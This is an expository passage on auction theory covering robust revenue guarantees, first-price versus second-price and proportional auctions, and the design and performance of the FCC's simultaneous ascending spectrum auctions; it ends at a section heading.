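A seller needs no prior to run an ascending auction without a reserve, but it may not earn her much. If two bidders value the item at 30 and 80, she gets 30. When bidders know what the item is worth to them, ascending and second-price auctions do well under several kinds of ignorance on the seller's part. Both formats can fail badly when bidders are unsure of the item's worth, and a first-price auction is then safer.

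### An extra bidder instead of a reserve

Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer showed in *Auctions versus Negotiations* (1996) that a seller gains more from attracting one more bidder than from choosing the best reserve price. With values uniform between 0 and 1, average revenue is:

| Bidders at the start | With the best reserve, 1/2 | With no reserve and one more bidder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
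| 2 | 5/12 | 1/2 |

René Kirkegaard later found a short proof. Suppose a seller with three bidders runs the best auction for two of them and, if neither buys, gives the item to the third for free. She earns 5/12, and the item always goes to one of the bidders. Among auctions where that is guaranteed, a second-price auction without a reserve raises the most revenue. With three bidders, it must therefore raise at least 5/12.

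The basic result requires that bidders' private values be drawn independently from one distribution and that no bidder value the item less than the seller does. The distribution must also be regular, meaning that $v-(1-F(v))/f(v)$ rises with the value $v$, where $F$ is the distribution function and $f$ its density. This expression, Myerson's virtual value, is the revenue from selling to a bidder with value $v$ minus what the seller must then leave to bidders with higher values. For the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$, it is $2v-1$.

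Regularity fails if values cluster in separate groups. Suppose a bidder's value is close to 1 nine times in ten and close to 20 otherwise. A seller with one bidder earns about 2 on average by charging 20. With two bidders and no reserve, she earns about 1.19, because both values are high only one time in a hundred.

The theorem also limits how much a seller loses by setting no reserve price. With $n$ bidders, an auction without a reserve earns at least as much as the best auction for $n-1$ bidders. The best auction for $n-1$ bidders earns at least $(n-1)/n$ as much as the best auction for $n$, because the seller could run the larger auction with an invented bidder and collect only the real bidders' payments. With ten bidders and no reserve, she therefore gets at least 90 per cent of the optimum for any regular distribution.

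### Private values and unknown beliefs

If bidders' values are correlated, a seller who knows their beliefs can raise revenue with side bets. In *Foundations of Dominant-Strategy Mechanisms*, Chung and Ely (2007) considered a seller who knows the distribution of values but nothing about beliefs. They showed that, under a regularity condition, no mechanism can guarantee her more revenue than the best auction with dominant strategies.

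For example, Ann and Bob might each value an item at 10 or 20. Both values are 10 with probability 0.4, both are 20 with probability 0.4, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 0.1. In one version of the best dominant-strategy auction, Ann may buy at the value Bob reports, and if she declines, Bob may buy at 20. By convention, an indifferent bidder tells the truth and buys. The seller earns 15 on average out of a possible 16, falling short because Ann pays only 10 when her value is 20 and Bob's is 10.

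If Ann's beliefs match this distribution, the seller can collect that 1 as well. The seller charges Ann 20 whenever Ann reports 20. If Ann reports 10, she must also accept a bet in which she pays 4 if Bob reports 20 and receives 1 if he reports 10. When Ann's value is 10, she thinks Bob's is 20 one time in five, so the bet is fair. When her value is 20, she thinks Bob's is 20 four times in five, so reporting 10 would on average gain her 2 on the item and lose her 3 on the bet.

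Now suppose that when Ann's value is 10, she thinks Bob is equally likely to have either value. She will accept only a bet at even odds. To deter her from lying when her value is 20, the stake must be at least 10/3. But the seller believes Bob's value is usually 10 when Ann's is, so the seller expects to lose 2 on the bet each time Ann's value is 10, or 1 on average, which cancels the gain. Betting in the other direction doesn't help, because Ann would then want to report 10 when her value is 20, and preventing that would cost the seller as much as the bet earned.

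In general, the worst-case beliefs of a bidder with value $v$ are those the seller would hold if she knew only that the bidder's value was $v$ or more. Benjamin Brooks explained in a 2026 lecture that this construction works when each bidder is tempted only to pretend to have the next lower value. If bidders are also tempted to tell other lies, there may be no beliefs under which every useful bet costs the seller as much as it earns her, and Chung and Ely give examples in which another mechanism has a higher guarantee.

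This result gives only limited support to familiar auctions, for two reasons. First, the seller considers Ann's worst-case beliefs wrong, and a seller who assumes that everyone's beliefs come from the same prior can sometimes guarantee more. Second, the best dominant-strategy auction need not be a second-price auction. In the example, a second-price auction without a reserve earns 14, and the seller has to know the distribution of values to know that she can earn 15.

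Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2021), in *Uncertainty in Mechanism Design*, start from a small doubt about beliefs instead of complete ignorance. They require that honesty be best for a bidder under every belief in some set, such as all beliefs that put 99 per cent weight on a baseline and 1 per cent on anything else. Suppose a bidder with value $t$ reports $\theta$ when the others' values are $s$, wins with probability $q(\theta,s)$ and pays $p(\theta,s)$. If the rules are smooth, a slight change in an honest report must make no difference to her on average:

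$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[t\,\frac{\partial q}{\partial\theta}(t,s)-\frac{\partial p}{\partial\theta}(t,s)\right]=0.$$

If this holds for every belief $\pi$ near the baseline, the expression in brackets must be zero for every $s$. Otherwise, shifting a little probability towards some $s$ would change the average. The allocation then determines how payments vary with the report for each $s$, not just on average. Lopomo and colleagues prove that honesty must be an ex post equilibrium if a higher report never reduces the chance of winning and bidders with nearby values have overlapping sets of beliefs.

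A second-price auction passes this test, but a first-price auction does not. With two bidders and uniform values, a first-price bidder with a value of 0.8 should bid 0.40. If she puts 1 per cent weight on a rival who bids slightly above 0.40, bidding 0.41 instead raises her expected profit from 0.317 to 0.321.

The overlap condition explains why side bets were still possible in their 2018 paper when doubts were small. There, bidders with different values could hold clearly different beliefs. The result also depends on how bidders handle doubt. Lopomo and colleagues cite work by Bose and Daripa (2009) on bidders who judge each choice by the worst belief they consider possible. A seller can extract almost the whole surplus from such bidders with a modified Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone accepts it.

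### Unknown values and unknown resale

Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes found that a seller who doesn't know the distribution of values can minimise her worst-case regret with a second-price auction and a random reserve. If values between 0 and 1 can have any joint distribution, she can draw the reserve from the density $1/p$ between $1/e$ and 1, as she would for a single buyer. When the highest value is $v$, the winner pays at least the reserve whenever the reserve is below $v$, so revenue averages at least $v-1/e$ and regret averages at most $1/e$. No auction can guarantee lower regret, because all but one of the bidders might value the item at zero, and $1/e$ is the lowest worst-case regret possible with a single buyer.

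Che studied a seller who has partial knowledge of the bidders' values but does not know how those values are correlated. According to Brooks and Du, he found that a second-price auction with a random reserve has the highest revenue guarantee within a class of "competitive" mechanisms.

If bidders can resell what they win, the seller has a reason not to favour weaker bidders. Suppose an established firm's value is uniform between 0 and 2 and a newcomer's is uniform between 0 and 1. In Myerson's optimal auction, the firm beats a newcomer with a value of 0.8 only if its own value is above 1.3. If its value is 1.6, it pays 1.3, whereas it would pay 0.8 in a second-price auction without a reserve.

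In Carroll and Segal's worst case for the seller, values become public after the auction and the losers compete to buy from the winner. The firm can then bid low, let the newcomer win and buy the item from him for 0.8. It has no reason to pay 1.3 in the auction, so the handicap earns the seller nothing. Under regularity conditions, the best auction is a version of the second-price auction with a separate reserve for each bidder. The seller still needs the distributions to set those reserves.

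### When bidders are unsure of the item's worth

Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber made the classic case for ascending auctions in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (1982). When similar bidders have independent private values, first-price, second-price and ascending auctions all earn the same revenue on average. Milgrom and Weber allowed values to be interdependent and signals to be affiliated, which roughly means that a high signal for one bidder makes high signals for the others more likely. An ascending auction then earns at least as much on average as a second-price auction, which earns at least as much as a first-price auction.

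The reason is that the price in an ascending auction reflects the losers' information. If a bidder with a good signal bids as if it were worse, her rivals, who probably have good signals too, still push up the price. She therefore gains less by holding back than she would in a first-price auction, where the winner's payment depends only on her own bid. This lets the seller leave her less profit.

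Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2019), in *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence*, keep the distribution of values fixed but assume that the seller doesn't know what the bidders know. They rank auctions by their lowest expected revenue over all possible information and all equilibria. In their example, two bidders compete for an item that is worth the same to both, and its value is uniform between 0 and 1:

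| What the bidders know | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Both know the value | 1/2 | 1/2 if both bid the value |
| Only one knows the value | 1/3 | Anything from 0 to 1/2 |
| The value is the higher of their two signals | 1/6 | 1/6 if both bid their signals |

In the second row, suppose the informed bidder in a second-price auction bids the value. The uninformed bidder then makes no profit whatever she bids, because whenever she wins she pays what the item is worth. She may therefore bid zero, which leaves the seller with nothing. Unlike the bad equilibria of second-price auctions with private values, this equilibrium doesn't rely on a dominated bid. A refinement that Abraham and colleagues proposed in 2014 singles it out. An ascending auction has the same weakness, since the uninformed bidder may leave at the start.

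In a first-price auction, the informed bidder cannot exploit her rival's absence this way. If the rival were sure to bid zero, the informed bidder would bid almost zero, and the rival could then profit by bidding slightly more. In equilibrium, the informed bidder bids half the value, and the uninformed bidder bids at random between 0 and 1/2. If the uninformed bidder bids 0.3, for example, she wins when the value is below 0.6. The value averages 0.3 in those cases, so she breaks even. The seller earns 1/3 on average.

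The third row is the worst case for a first-price auction. One bidder, chosen at random, sees the true value $v$. The other sees a lower number, which is below $x$ with probability $\sqrt{x/v}$. Neither knows which of them saw the value, and the two signals are independent. Each bidder knows that the item is worth at least her signal, but if she wins, she learns that it is worth no more, which is an extreme winner's curse. In equilibrium, each bids a third of her signal.

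At these bids, no bidder gains or loses by bidding higher. A bidder with a signal of 0.36 bids 0.12, wins with probability 0.6 and expects a profit of 0.144. If she bids 0.213, as she would with a signal of 0.64, she wins with probability 0.8 and still expects 0.144. If bids were any lower, some bidder would want to raise hers. This suggests why revenue cannot fall below 1/6, which the three authors had proved in 2017.

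They find that no auction has a higher revenue guarantee than the first-price auction within a broad class where the highest bidder always wins and, with independent private values, bids rise with values. They extend the comparison to ascending auctions and, for common values, to auctions with the same reserve price.

This doesn't contradict Milgrom and Weber's theorem, which assumes that bidders are equally well informed and play the symmetric equilibrium in which better signals lead to higher bids. If Bergemann and colleagues impose those assumptions on common-value auctions, all three formats have the same guarantee. The ascending auction's advantage comes from correlation between signals, and in the worst case the signals are independent. The first-price auction has a strictly higher guarantee only if the seller also allows for unequal information or for equilibria in which some bidders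 effectively drop out.

### Selling in proportion to bids

A seller who can design any rules can guarantee more revenue than a first-price auction does. Brooks and Du (2021), in *Optimal Auction Design with Common Values*, find that the best mechanism is a "proportional auction". Each bidder submits a number, then receives a share of the item and makes a payment, both in proportion to that number. If the item is indivisible, the shares are probabilities of winning.

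The version that always sells the whole item is the simplest to analyse. With two bidders and a uniform common value $v$, let $x$ be the sum of their bids. Together they pay

$$T(x)=\frac12\left(1-\frac{1-e^{-x}}{x}\right).$$

If two bidders bid 3 and 1, they get 75 and 25 per cent of the item and pay 0.28 and 0.09, respectively. Raising a bid increases the bidder's share, but it also raises the price of the whole item.

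In any equilibrium, neither bidder can gain by raising her bid slightly. Adding up the two bidders' conditions gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{v}{x}-\frac{1-e^{-x}}{2x}\right]\leq 0.$$

Average revenue is $\mathbb{E}[T(x)]$. Adding a quantity that is zero or negative cannot increase it, so

$$\mathbb{E}[T(x)]\ \geq\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac12-\frac{1-v-e^{-x}}{x}\right].$$

For each $v$, the expression on the right is smallest when $x$ satisfies $v=1-(1+x)e^{-x}$, where it equals $1/2-e^{-x}$. The average of this minimum over all $v$ between 0 and 1 is 1/4. The seller is therefore guaranteed an expected revenue of at least 1/4, whatever the bidders know. As with a linear contract, a fact about the agents' incentives gives a lower bound on the designer's payoff.

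The seller can do better still by keeping part of the item when bids are low. In the best auction for this example, if the bids add up to less than 1.79, each bidder gets a share equal to her bid divided by 1.79, and the seller keeps the rest. If they add up to more, the seller divides the whole item among the bidders in proportion to their bids.

| Selling method | Guarantee with two bidders | Limit with many bidders |
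|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | 0 | 0 |
| Best fixed price, 1/4 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| First-price auction | 0.167 | 0.25 |
| Proportional auction that always sells | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Best proportional auction | 0.28 | 0.5 |

The item is worth 0.5 on average, so with many bidders a proportional auction guarantees the seller nearly all of the item's expected value. Brooks and Du prove that this remains true if she is wrong about the distribution of the value. Brooks, Du and Feffer (2025), in *Compound Proportional Auctions*, extend the approach to bidders with different and interdependent values. The seller knows only each bidder's expected value and an upper limit, and she sells in a series of rounds.

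Proportional auctions are unfamiliar, though. The closest real example Brooks and Du could find is the voucher auctions that privatised Soviet state assets in the 1990s. The rules suit divisible goods such as shares or wheat better than a painting, which the seller would have to award by lottery. The guarantee also assumes that bidders reach an equilibrium, and working out how to bid is harder than in an ascending auction with private values.

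### Which ignorance each format withstands

The first-price auction's advantage over the second-price auction depends on bidders being unsure of their own values. If bidders know their own values and avoid dominated bids, a second-price auction earns the second-highest value, whatever they know or believe about one another. In a first-price auction, bidders who know all the values bid the price up to that same level, so the auction's guaranteed revenue can't be higher. When bidders know less about one another's values, a first-price auction can earn strictly less, as Hanming Fang and Stephen Morris showed in an example with two possible values.

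A furniture seller whose bidders know their own tastes can therefore use an ascending auction without worrying about their beliefs. If she has many similar bidders, she loses little by setting no reserve price. An ascending auction is riskier for a seller of drilling rights who suspects that one company has much better data than the rest, because the others may drop out immediately.

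## How the simultaneous ascending auction works

In 1993, the US Congress ordered the government to auction mobile-phone spectrum. *Auction Research Evolving* (Milgrom, 2020) explains why selling these related licences one after another in ordinary ascending auctions would have worked poorly. A company planning a national network would have had to bid for Chicago and Los Angeles without knowing what New York and Boston would cost. Sealed bids on all licences at once would also have left bidders guessing. In earlier sales of American mineral rights and Australian spectrum by this method, bidders with limited budgets bid high on a few items and often guessed wrong about which ones they could win. Many other items drew only very low bids.

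Milgrom and Wilson proposed selling all the licences at the same time at rising prices, and Preston McAfee proposed a similar design. Milgrom had in mind the silent auctions that charities hold, where guests write bids on a sheet of paper in front of each item. A guest can start with the item she likes best and switch to another if the first becomes too expensive. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses spectrum in the United States, adopted the simultaneous ascending auction in 1994.

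### What each rule is for

Bidders bid in rounds and cannot see one another's bids during a round. After each round, the auctioneer announces the highest bid so far on each item, called the standing high bid, and gives bidders time to revise their plans. The bidder who made the standing high bid on an item will get it at that price unless someone outbids her.

A new bid must exceed the standing one by a minimum increment. Small increments let prices adjust finely but make the auction slow.

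Bidding stays open on every item until a round passes without a new bid on any of them. Charity auctions instead close at a fixed time, so a guest can bid in the last few seconds and leave nobody time to respond. McAfee's design would have closed each item separately once bidding on it had stopped for some number of rounds. Milgrom objected that a bidder might then give up on her favourite licence too early because she feared her second choice was about to close.

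If bidding on every licence stays open until the auction ends, bidders may be tempted to wait and watch. The activity rule prevents this by barring a bidder from bidding for more spectrum than she did in the previous round. If the licences are the same size and she drops from three to two, she can't go back to three. Bidders can therefore learn something from early prices about the competition they will face.

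### Why prices clear the market

A bidder bids straightforwardly if in each round she bids for the set of items that is most profitable for her at current prices. If she holds the standing bid on an item, its price to her is that bid. Otherwise, its price is one increment above the standing bid. Items are substitutes for her if a higher price for one never lowers her demand for another. For example, licences are substitutes for a firm that needs one and would accept any of several.

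Milgrom (2000), in *Putting Auction Theory to Work*, states the main theorem. Suppose that the items are substitutes for every bidder, that everyone bids straightforwardly, and that opening prices are low enough for each item to attract a bid. Let $I_m$ be the increment on item $m$, $A_l$ the set of items that bidder $l$ wins, and $v_l(T)$ her value for any set $T$. The final prices and allocation are then a competitive equilibrium of an economy in which her values are

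$$\hat v_l(T)=v_l(T)-\sum_{m\in T\setminus A_l} I_m .$$

In a competitive equilibrium, every bidder gets what she most wants at the going prices, and any unsold item has a price of zero. A bidder's adjusted values equal her true values for the items she won and are one bid increment lower for each item she did not win.

While a bidder has the standing high bid on item A, the price of A stays fixed and only other prices can rise. Because the items are substitutes, those increases cannot make her want A any less, so she never regrets a standing bid. When bidding stops, she holds a set she would still choose, given that she would have to bid an extra increment for anything else. Each item has only one standing high bidder, so no item goes to two bidders.

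This also limits how much value the auction can lose. Let $p(T)$ be the total of the final standing bids on the items in $T$. For any other way of dividing the items, in which bidder $l$ would get $T_l$,

$$v_l(A_l)-p(A_l)\ \geq\ v_l(T_l)-p(T_l)-\sum_{m\in T_l\setminus A_l}I_m .$$

When we add this up over all bidders, the prices cancel because both allocations include the same items. The total value of the auction's allocation therefore falls short of the maximum by at most $\sum_m I_m$, or one increment per item.

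The seller doesn't need a prior. She sets opening prices and increments, and the bound holds for every combination of values under which the items are substitutes. Like the guarantee of a linear contract, the bound covers a set of environments, but it applies to the total value to bidders, not the seller's revenue. Bidders don't need beliefs about one another to bid straightforwardly. Milgrom adds that even after odd early bids, prices will reach an equilibrium if they are still low enough when straightforward bidding begins.

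He gives much of the credit for this analysis to Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford, who in 1982 studied a similar process in which firms compete for workers by raising wages.

### Three bidders and two items

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara each want one of two items, A and B. Ann values A at 10 and B at 6, Bob values them at 8 and 7, and Cara values either at 5. Opening prices are zero and the increment is 1. In the first round, Ann and Bob both bid on A, and the auctioneer breaks the tie in Ann's favour. Cara, who is indifferent, bids on B.

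| Round | New bids | Standing bid on A | Standing bid on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann and Bob bid 1 on A, Cara bids 1 on B | Ann, 1 | Cara, 1 |
| 2 | Bob bids 2 on A | Bob, 2 | Cara, 1 |
| 3 | Ann bids 3 on A | Ann, 3 | Cara, 1 |
| 4 | Bob bids 2 on B | Ann, 3 | Bob, 2 |
| 5 | Cara bids 3 on B | Ann, 3 | Cara, 3 |
| 6 | Bob bids 4 on A | Bob, 4 | Cara, 3 |
| 7 | Ann bids 5 on A | Ann, 5 | Cara, 3 |
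| 8 | Bob bids 4 on B | Ann, 5 | Bob, 4 |
| 9 | None | Ann, 5 | Bob, 4 |

Bob switches to B in round 4 because A would cost him 4 and leave him a profit of 4, while B would cost him 2 and leave him a profit of 5. Cara stops bidding in round 9 because B would cost her 5, which is all it is worth to her.

Ann's item is worth 10 to her and Bob's is worth 7 to him, for a total of 17. The next best allocation, which gives A to Ann and B to Cara, is worth 15. With any increment below 1, the auction loses less than 2 in value, so it must end with the best allocation.

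With very small increments, the prices would end close to 6 for A and 5 for B. At those prices Cara has nothing to gain, Bob would earn 2 from either item, and Ann prefers A. Lower prices would not clear the market, because Cara would want B if it cost less than 5, and Bob would want A if its price were less than 1 above B's.

These prices also equal the cost that each winner's presence imposes on the others. Without Ann, Bob would get A and Cara would get B, for a total value of 13. With Ann, their total is only 7, Bob's value for B. The difference of 6 is the price Ann pays. The same calculation for Bob gives 15 − 10 = 5.

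The Vickrey auction extends the second-price auction to several items. It takes sealed bids and charges each winner the value that the other bidders lose because that winner takes part, so truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. When each bidder wants only one item, these charges equal the lowest equilibrium prices. A bidder in the ascending auction can then gain little by departing from straightforward bidding if the others stick to it.

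### When items are worth more together

Now suppose Dana values the pair at 10 and one item alone at 0. Eli wants one item and values either at 6.

No competitive equilibrium exists in this case. If Dana buys both items, each must cost at least 6 to keep Eli from wanting one, so the pair costs at least 12, more than it is worth to her. If she doesn't buy both, at least one item goes unsold and its price must be zero. The other must then cost at least 10 to keep Dana from wanting the pair. But Eli would take the free item, which leaves the expensive one unsold at a positive price.

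Dana bids on both items and Eli bids on whichever is cheaper, so the two prices rise together to about 5. If Eli then outbids her on A, she is left with a standing bid of 5 on B, an item that is useless to her by itself. Her demand for B has fallen because the price of A has risen, which cannot happen when items are substitutes.

If she stops there, she loses 5. If she carries on, Eli competes until both items cost about 6, and she pays 12 for a pair worth 10. If she had foreseen this, she would have stayed out. Eli would then have won an item for almost nothing, and the total value would have been 6 instead of 10. But if Eli's value had been 4, she could have bought the pair for about 8 and gained 2. So she needs to guess Eli's value before deciding how to bid.

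Economists call this the exposure problem. The FCC tried to ease it by letting bidders withdraw bids for a penalty, but Milgrom notes that this does not remove the problem. Package bidding would protect Dana from winning only half of what she needs, but it makes the auction more complicated.

Milgrom also proved a converse to the substitutes theorem. Suppose there are at least two bidders, and the class of possible valuations includes all those under which items are substitutes and at least one other. Then some combination of valuations from that class has no competitive equilibrium. Faruk Gul and Ennio Stacchetti announced a similar result shortly afterwards.

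With two items, the proof generalizes the example. Suppose A is worth $a$ to one bidder, B is worth $b$, and the pair is worth $a+b+c$, where $c$ is positive. Add a rival who wants only one item and would pay $a+0.6c$ for A or $b+0.6c$ for B. The first bidder must get both items in any competitive equilibrium, because that allocation gives the highest total value. But the prices that would keep the rival from buying either item add up to at least $a+b+1.2c$, which is more than the pair is worth to the first bidder, so no competitive equilibrium exists. For Dana and Eli, $a$ and $b$ are zero and $c$ is 10.

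The converse means only that some combination of valuations has no market-clearing prices. If Eli valued each item at only 4, a price of 4.5 for each would clear the market. Market-clearing prices also exist if two bidders want only the pair and value it at 10 and 8. The problem arises when items are complements for one bidder and substitutes for another whose values are high enough.

Milgrom recalls that this problem came up when Australian regulators proposed "postage stamp" licences, each covering a tiny area and a thin slice of spectrum. Phone companies would have combined them as they liked. But the smaller the licences, the more of them a company needs before any is useful, and the regulators shelved the idea because of concerns about this complementarity.

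### Buying less to keep prices down

Even when items are substitutes, a bidder who wants several may do better by not bidding straightforwardly. Suppose the seller has two identical items. A large firm values each at 10, and a small firm wants only one, which it values at 9. Straightforward bidding raises both prices to about 9, so the large firm buys both for about 18 and gains about 2. If it bids for only one item from the start, the auction ends at once, each firm gets an item for almost nothing, and the large firm gains nearly 10.

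Economists call this demand reduction. It lowers the seller's revenue from 18 to almost zero, but total value only from 20 to 19.

Settling for one item pays only if the rival's value is high enough. If the small firm valued an item at 4, the large firm would gain 12 by buying both. The large firm therefore needs beliefs about its rival, which straightforward bidding did not require. Suppose it thinks the small firm's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. If the small firm is still bidding at a price of $p$, its value averages $(10+p)/2$, so outlasting it earns $2\times(10-(10+p)/2)=10-p$ on average. Settling for one item at once also earns $10-p$. At every price, the large firm would therefore settle if it expected the rival's value to be even slightly higher.

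Ausubel (2004) explains in *An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects* that the same incentive exists whenever identical items sell at one price. In a simultaneous ascending auction, bidders switch to whichever item is cheaper, so similar items tend to sell for similar prices. He and Peter Cramton showed that when bidders have private information, every equilibrium of a single-price auction sometimes gives items to bidders who don't value them most. He and Jesse Schwartz analysed an auction in which two bidders take turns. In the only reasonable equilibrium, the first bids the opening price on slightly more than half the items, the second takes the rest at the next possible price, and the auction ends. A German spectrum auction in 1999 went almost exactly this way.

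### Clinching

Ausubel's remedy is an ascending auction in which the price that a bidder pays for one unit doesn't depend on how long she competes for another. The auctioneer raises a single price, and bidders say how many units they want. At each price, she checks whether any bidder's rivals together want fewer units than are for sale. If they do, that bidder has "clinched" the difference and pays the current price for it. If $M$ units are for sale and bidder $j$ wants $x_j$ of them, bidder $i$ has clinched

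$$C_i=\max\Big(0,\ M-\sum_{j\neq i}x_j\Big)$$

units so far.

In the example with two items, the small firm never wants more than one, so the large firm clinches its first item immediately, at a price of zero. It clinches the second when the small firm leaves at 9. It pays 9 in total and gains 11. It would have gained only 10 by asking for one item, so it has no reason to reduce its demand.

Ausubel's own example, loosely based on the first American spectrum auction, has five identical licences and five bidders, none of whom may win more than three. Their values, in millions of dollars, are:

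| Bidder | First licence | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 123 | 113 | 103 |
| B | 75 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 125 | 125 | 49 |
| D | 85 | 65 | 7 |
| E | 45 | 25 | 5 |

When the price reaches 65, bidder D cuts her demand from two licences to one. A's rivals then want only four of the five licences, so A clinches one at 65. At 75, B leaves, and A and C each clinch one. At 85, D leaves, and A and C each clinch another. A pays 65 + 75 + 85 = 225 for three licences, C pays 75 + 85 = 160 for two, and the seller collects 385.

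If all five licences had to sell at the same price, A could buy three at 85 and gain 84, or buy two at 75 and gain 86. She would buy two, so D would win a licence that is worth 18 more to A than to D. The seller would collect only 375. Clinching therefore raises both revenue and efficiency in this example, although Ausubel notes that it can also lower revenue. A single price of 85 would have earned the seller 425, but A gains more by keeping the price at 75.

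With private values, the clinching auction gives the same result as the Vickrey auction if everyone reports honestly how many units they want. Unlike with sealed bids, winners don't have to reveal how much more they would have paid. Revealing this might weaken their position in later negotiations with suppliers. Bidders with tight budgets can also find it easier to express their values. If A had 240 million dollars to spend, she could still buy all three licences by clinching, but she could not afford to submit a sealed demand schedule with all three bids above 85 million, which would commit her to more than 255 million.

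In *An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects*, Ausubel claimed that honest bidding is always an ex post equilibrium, even after unexpected bids earlier in the auction. Okamoto (2018), in a comment on the paper, found a counterexample and modified the rules so that the claim holds.

The main drawback is that identical items sell at different prices. Ausubel and Milgrom (2001) point out in *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding* that this is sometimes illegal and that many people consider it unfair. In their example, two bidders each value one item at 12. A second item is worth an additional 1 to the first bidder and 8 to the second. Each wins one item, but the first pays 8 and the second pays 1, because each pays what the item would have been worth to the other. Ausubel's rule also applies only to identical items, and his analysis assumes that each additional unit is worth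 no more to a bidder than the previous one.

### A revenue guarantee that assumes little about bidders

Milgrom's theorem holds for a wide range of bidder values but assumes that bidders behave in one particular way. *Rank-Guaranteed Auctions* (He, Li and Zhong, 2024) assumes much less about behaviour and studies how much revenue the seller can still count on.

In this auction, the seller first chooses a menu of bundles, which may overlap. She then runs ascending auctions for all the bundles at the same time. Bids are binding, and bidders may quit only when they have no standing high bid. Those who quit can't return. When bidding stops, the seller picks the combination of non-overlapping bundles that brings in the most money, and the winners pay what they bid. If the menu contains only single items, this is close to a simultaneous ascending auction.

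For a menu of $K$ bundles and at least $K+1$ bidders, He and colleagues prove that, as increments shrink, revenue is at least what the seller would get by choosing the best combination of bundles and selling each at the $(K+1)$th-highest value bidders place on it. They assume only that no bidder plays an obviously dominated strategy, meaning one whose best result is no better than the worst result of some alternative.

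The idea of the proof is to look at the bidders who lose. When the auction ends, at most $K$ bidders have standing high bids. Among the $K+1$ bidders who value a bundle most, at least one must therefore have quit. Quitting earns her exactly zero. If the bundle's price was still below her value, she could instead have bid an amount below her value and never raised it. At worst she would have earned zero, and she might have made a profit. Quitting was therefore an obvious mistake unless the price had nearly reached her value. (The full proof also deals with bundles whose price could not have affected the seller's final choice.)

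For Ann, Bob and Cara, the menu is A and B, so the seller's guarantee depends on the third-highest values. These are 5 and 5, so the seller gets at least 10, compared with 11 at the equilibrium prices. The demand-reduction example has only two firms, so the theorem guarantees nothing. If a third firm valued each item at 8, the seller would be guaranteed at least about 16. The large firm could still settle for one item, but it would no longer pay a price near zero.

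The Vickrey auction has no such guarantee when bidders can buy packages. Suppose 100 bidders each value a pair of items at 1, and two of them value a single item just as much. The Vickrey auction gives those two an item each and charges them nothing, because neither one's presence reduces the total value the other bidders receive. The auction by He and colleagues earns at least 1 from the same bidders.

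A larger menu allows better allocations but weakens the guarantee. With 12 licences, the choice looks like this:

| Menu | Number of bundles | Value that counts for each bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 4,095 | 4,096th-highest |
| Single licences | 12 | 13th-highest |
| All 12 as one lot | 1 | 2nd-highest |

A seller who knows something about the bidders' preferences can choose a short menu. If no bidder values a bundle at more than the sum of its parts, offering only single licences preserves the guarantee's benchmark. If every bidder values the whole lot at least as much as the sum of its parts, however it is divided, the seller can offer just the whole lot in an ordinary ascending auction.

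He and colleagues also consider a seller who knows how a typical bidder's values are distributed but not how different bidders' values are related. Her worst-case expected revenue is at most $K^2\bar v/N$ below the highest expected total value she could guarantee with the same menu, where $\bar v$ is the highest possible value of a bundle and $N$ is the number of bidders. For two items sold singly, worth up to 10 each, and 100 bidders, the shortfall is at most 0.4. The bound is too weak to be useful for 12 licences sold singly and 20 bidders, because it allows a shortfall of more than seven times the highest possible value of a licence.

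The result still holds in a weaker form under some collusion and irrationality. If $j$ bidders behave in ways the theorem doesn't allow for, the guarantee uses the $(K+1+j)$th-highest values instead. If all bidders belong to cartels of two, it uses the $(2K+1)$th-highest.

The simultaneous ascending auction does not ensure that the items go to those who value them most. Bidding above one's value is not obviously dominated, because it might help. For instance, a bidder who wants one item may push up the price of another so that separate bids beat a rival's bid for all the items. If the plan fails, he may have to buy the other item, which he doesn't want.

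He and his colleagues say their auction suits some online advertising, where the menu is small enough for a handful of bidders to provide useful competition. In spectrum auctions, they say, the menu may be too large and the bidders too few.

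## How simultaneous ascending auctions have performed

Milgrom proved that a simultaneous ascending auction loses at most one bid increment of value per item, whatever the bidders' values are, if the items are substitutes and everyone bids straightforwardly. Since 1994, governments have used this format and close variants of it to sell spectrum, often when one of those two assumptions failed.

### The American sales of the 1990s

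Ronald Coase proposed auctioning spectrum in 1959, but for decades the FCC gave licences away, first through hearings at which applicants argued their merits and later by lottery. Some participants at hearings in 1986 still worried that firms would pass the cost of licences on to their customers, or that auctions would concentrate the market. The Technology Policy Institute's *Beauty Contests to Auctions Spectrum Series* (2024) says auctions became law anyway mainly because the government needed money and the old system had stopped working. Revenue was only one goal of the 1993 law, which also told the FCC to promote efficient use of spectrum, rapid deployment and competition.

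Between July 1994 and July 1996, the FCC held nine auctions, which assigned thousands of licences to hundreds of firms and raised about $20 billion. Cramton (1997), in *The FCC Spectrum Auctions*, judged the format remarkably successful after the first six. Similar licences sold for similar prices, and firms assembled efficient groups of licences. He reached the same view in his later study of all nine, *The Efficiency of the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, and credited the open rounds, which let bidders change their plans as they learned from one another's bids.

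High revenue does not show that the licences went to the right firms. Some winners never paid. NextWave, the largest winner in the 1996 sale of "C-block" licences to smaller firms, bid $4.7 billion and filed for bankruptcy two years later. Similar prices for similar licences are also weak evidence that an auction worked well, because bidders who switch between the licences even out their prices even if everyone is holding back. In the German sale described below, all ten blocks sold at the same price after almost no competition.

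The groups of licences that firms assembled are better evidence, but a firm's network can be sensible and still too small. Fox and Bajari call the concern about intimidation and demand reduction in FCC auctions "well founded". Their estimates for the C-block sale suggest that a few large regional licences would have created more value than the hundreds of small ones on offer.

An allocation that maximises the bidders' total value may still be bad for consumers, as Klemperer (2002) points out in *What Really Matters in Auction Design*. Suppose two phone companies each earn 60 if they have the market to themselves and 40 if a third company enters, and the entrant would earn 30. The incumbents would together pay up to 40 to keep the entrant out, but the entrant would pay only up to 30 to get in.

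### Messages in the last three digits

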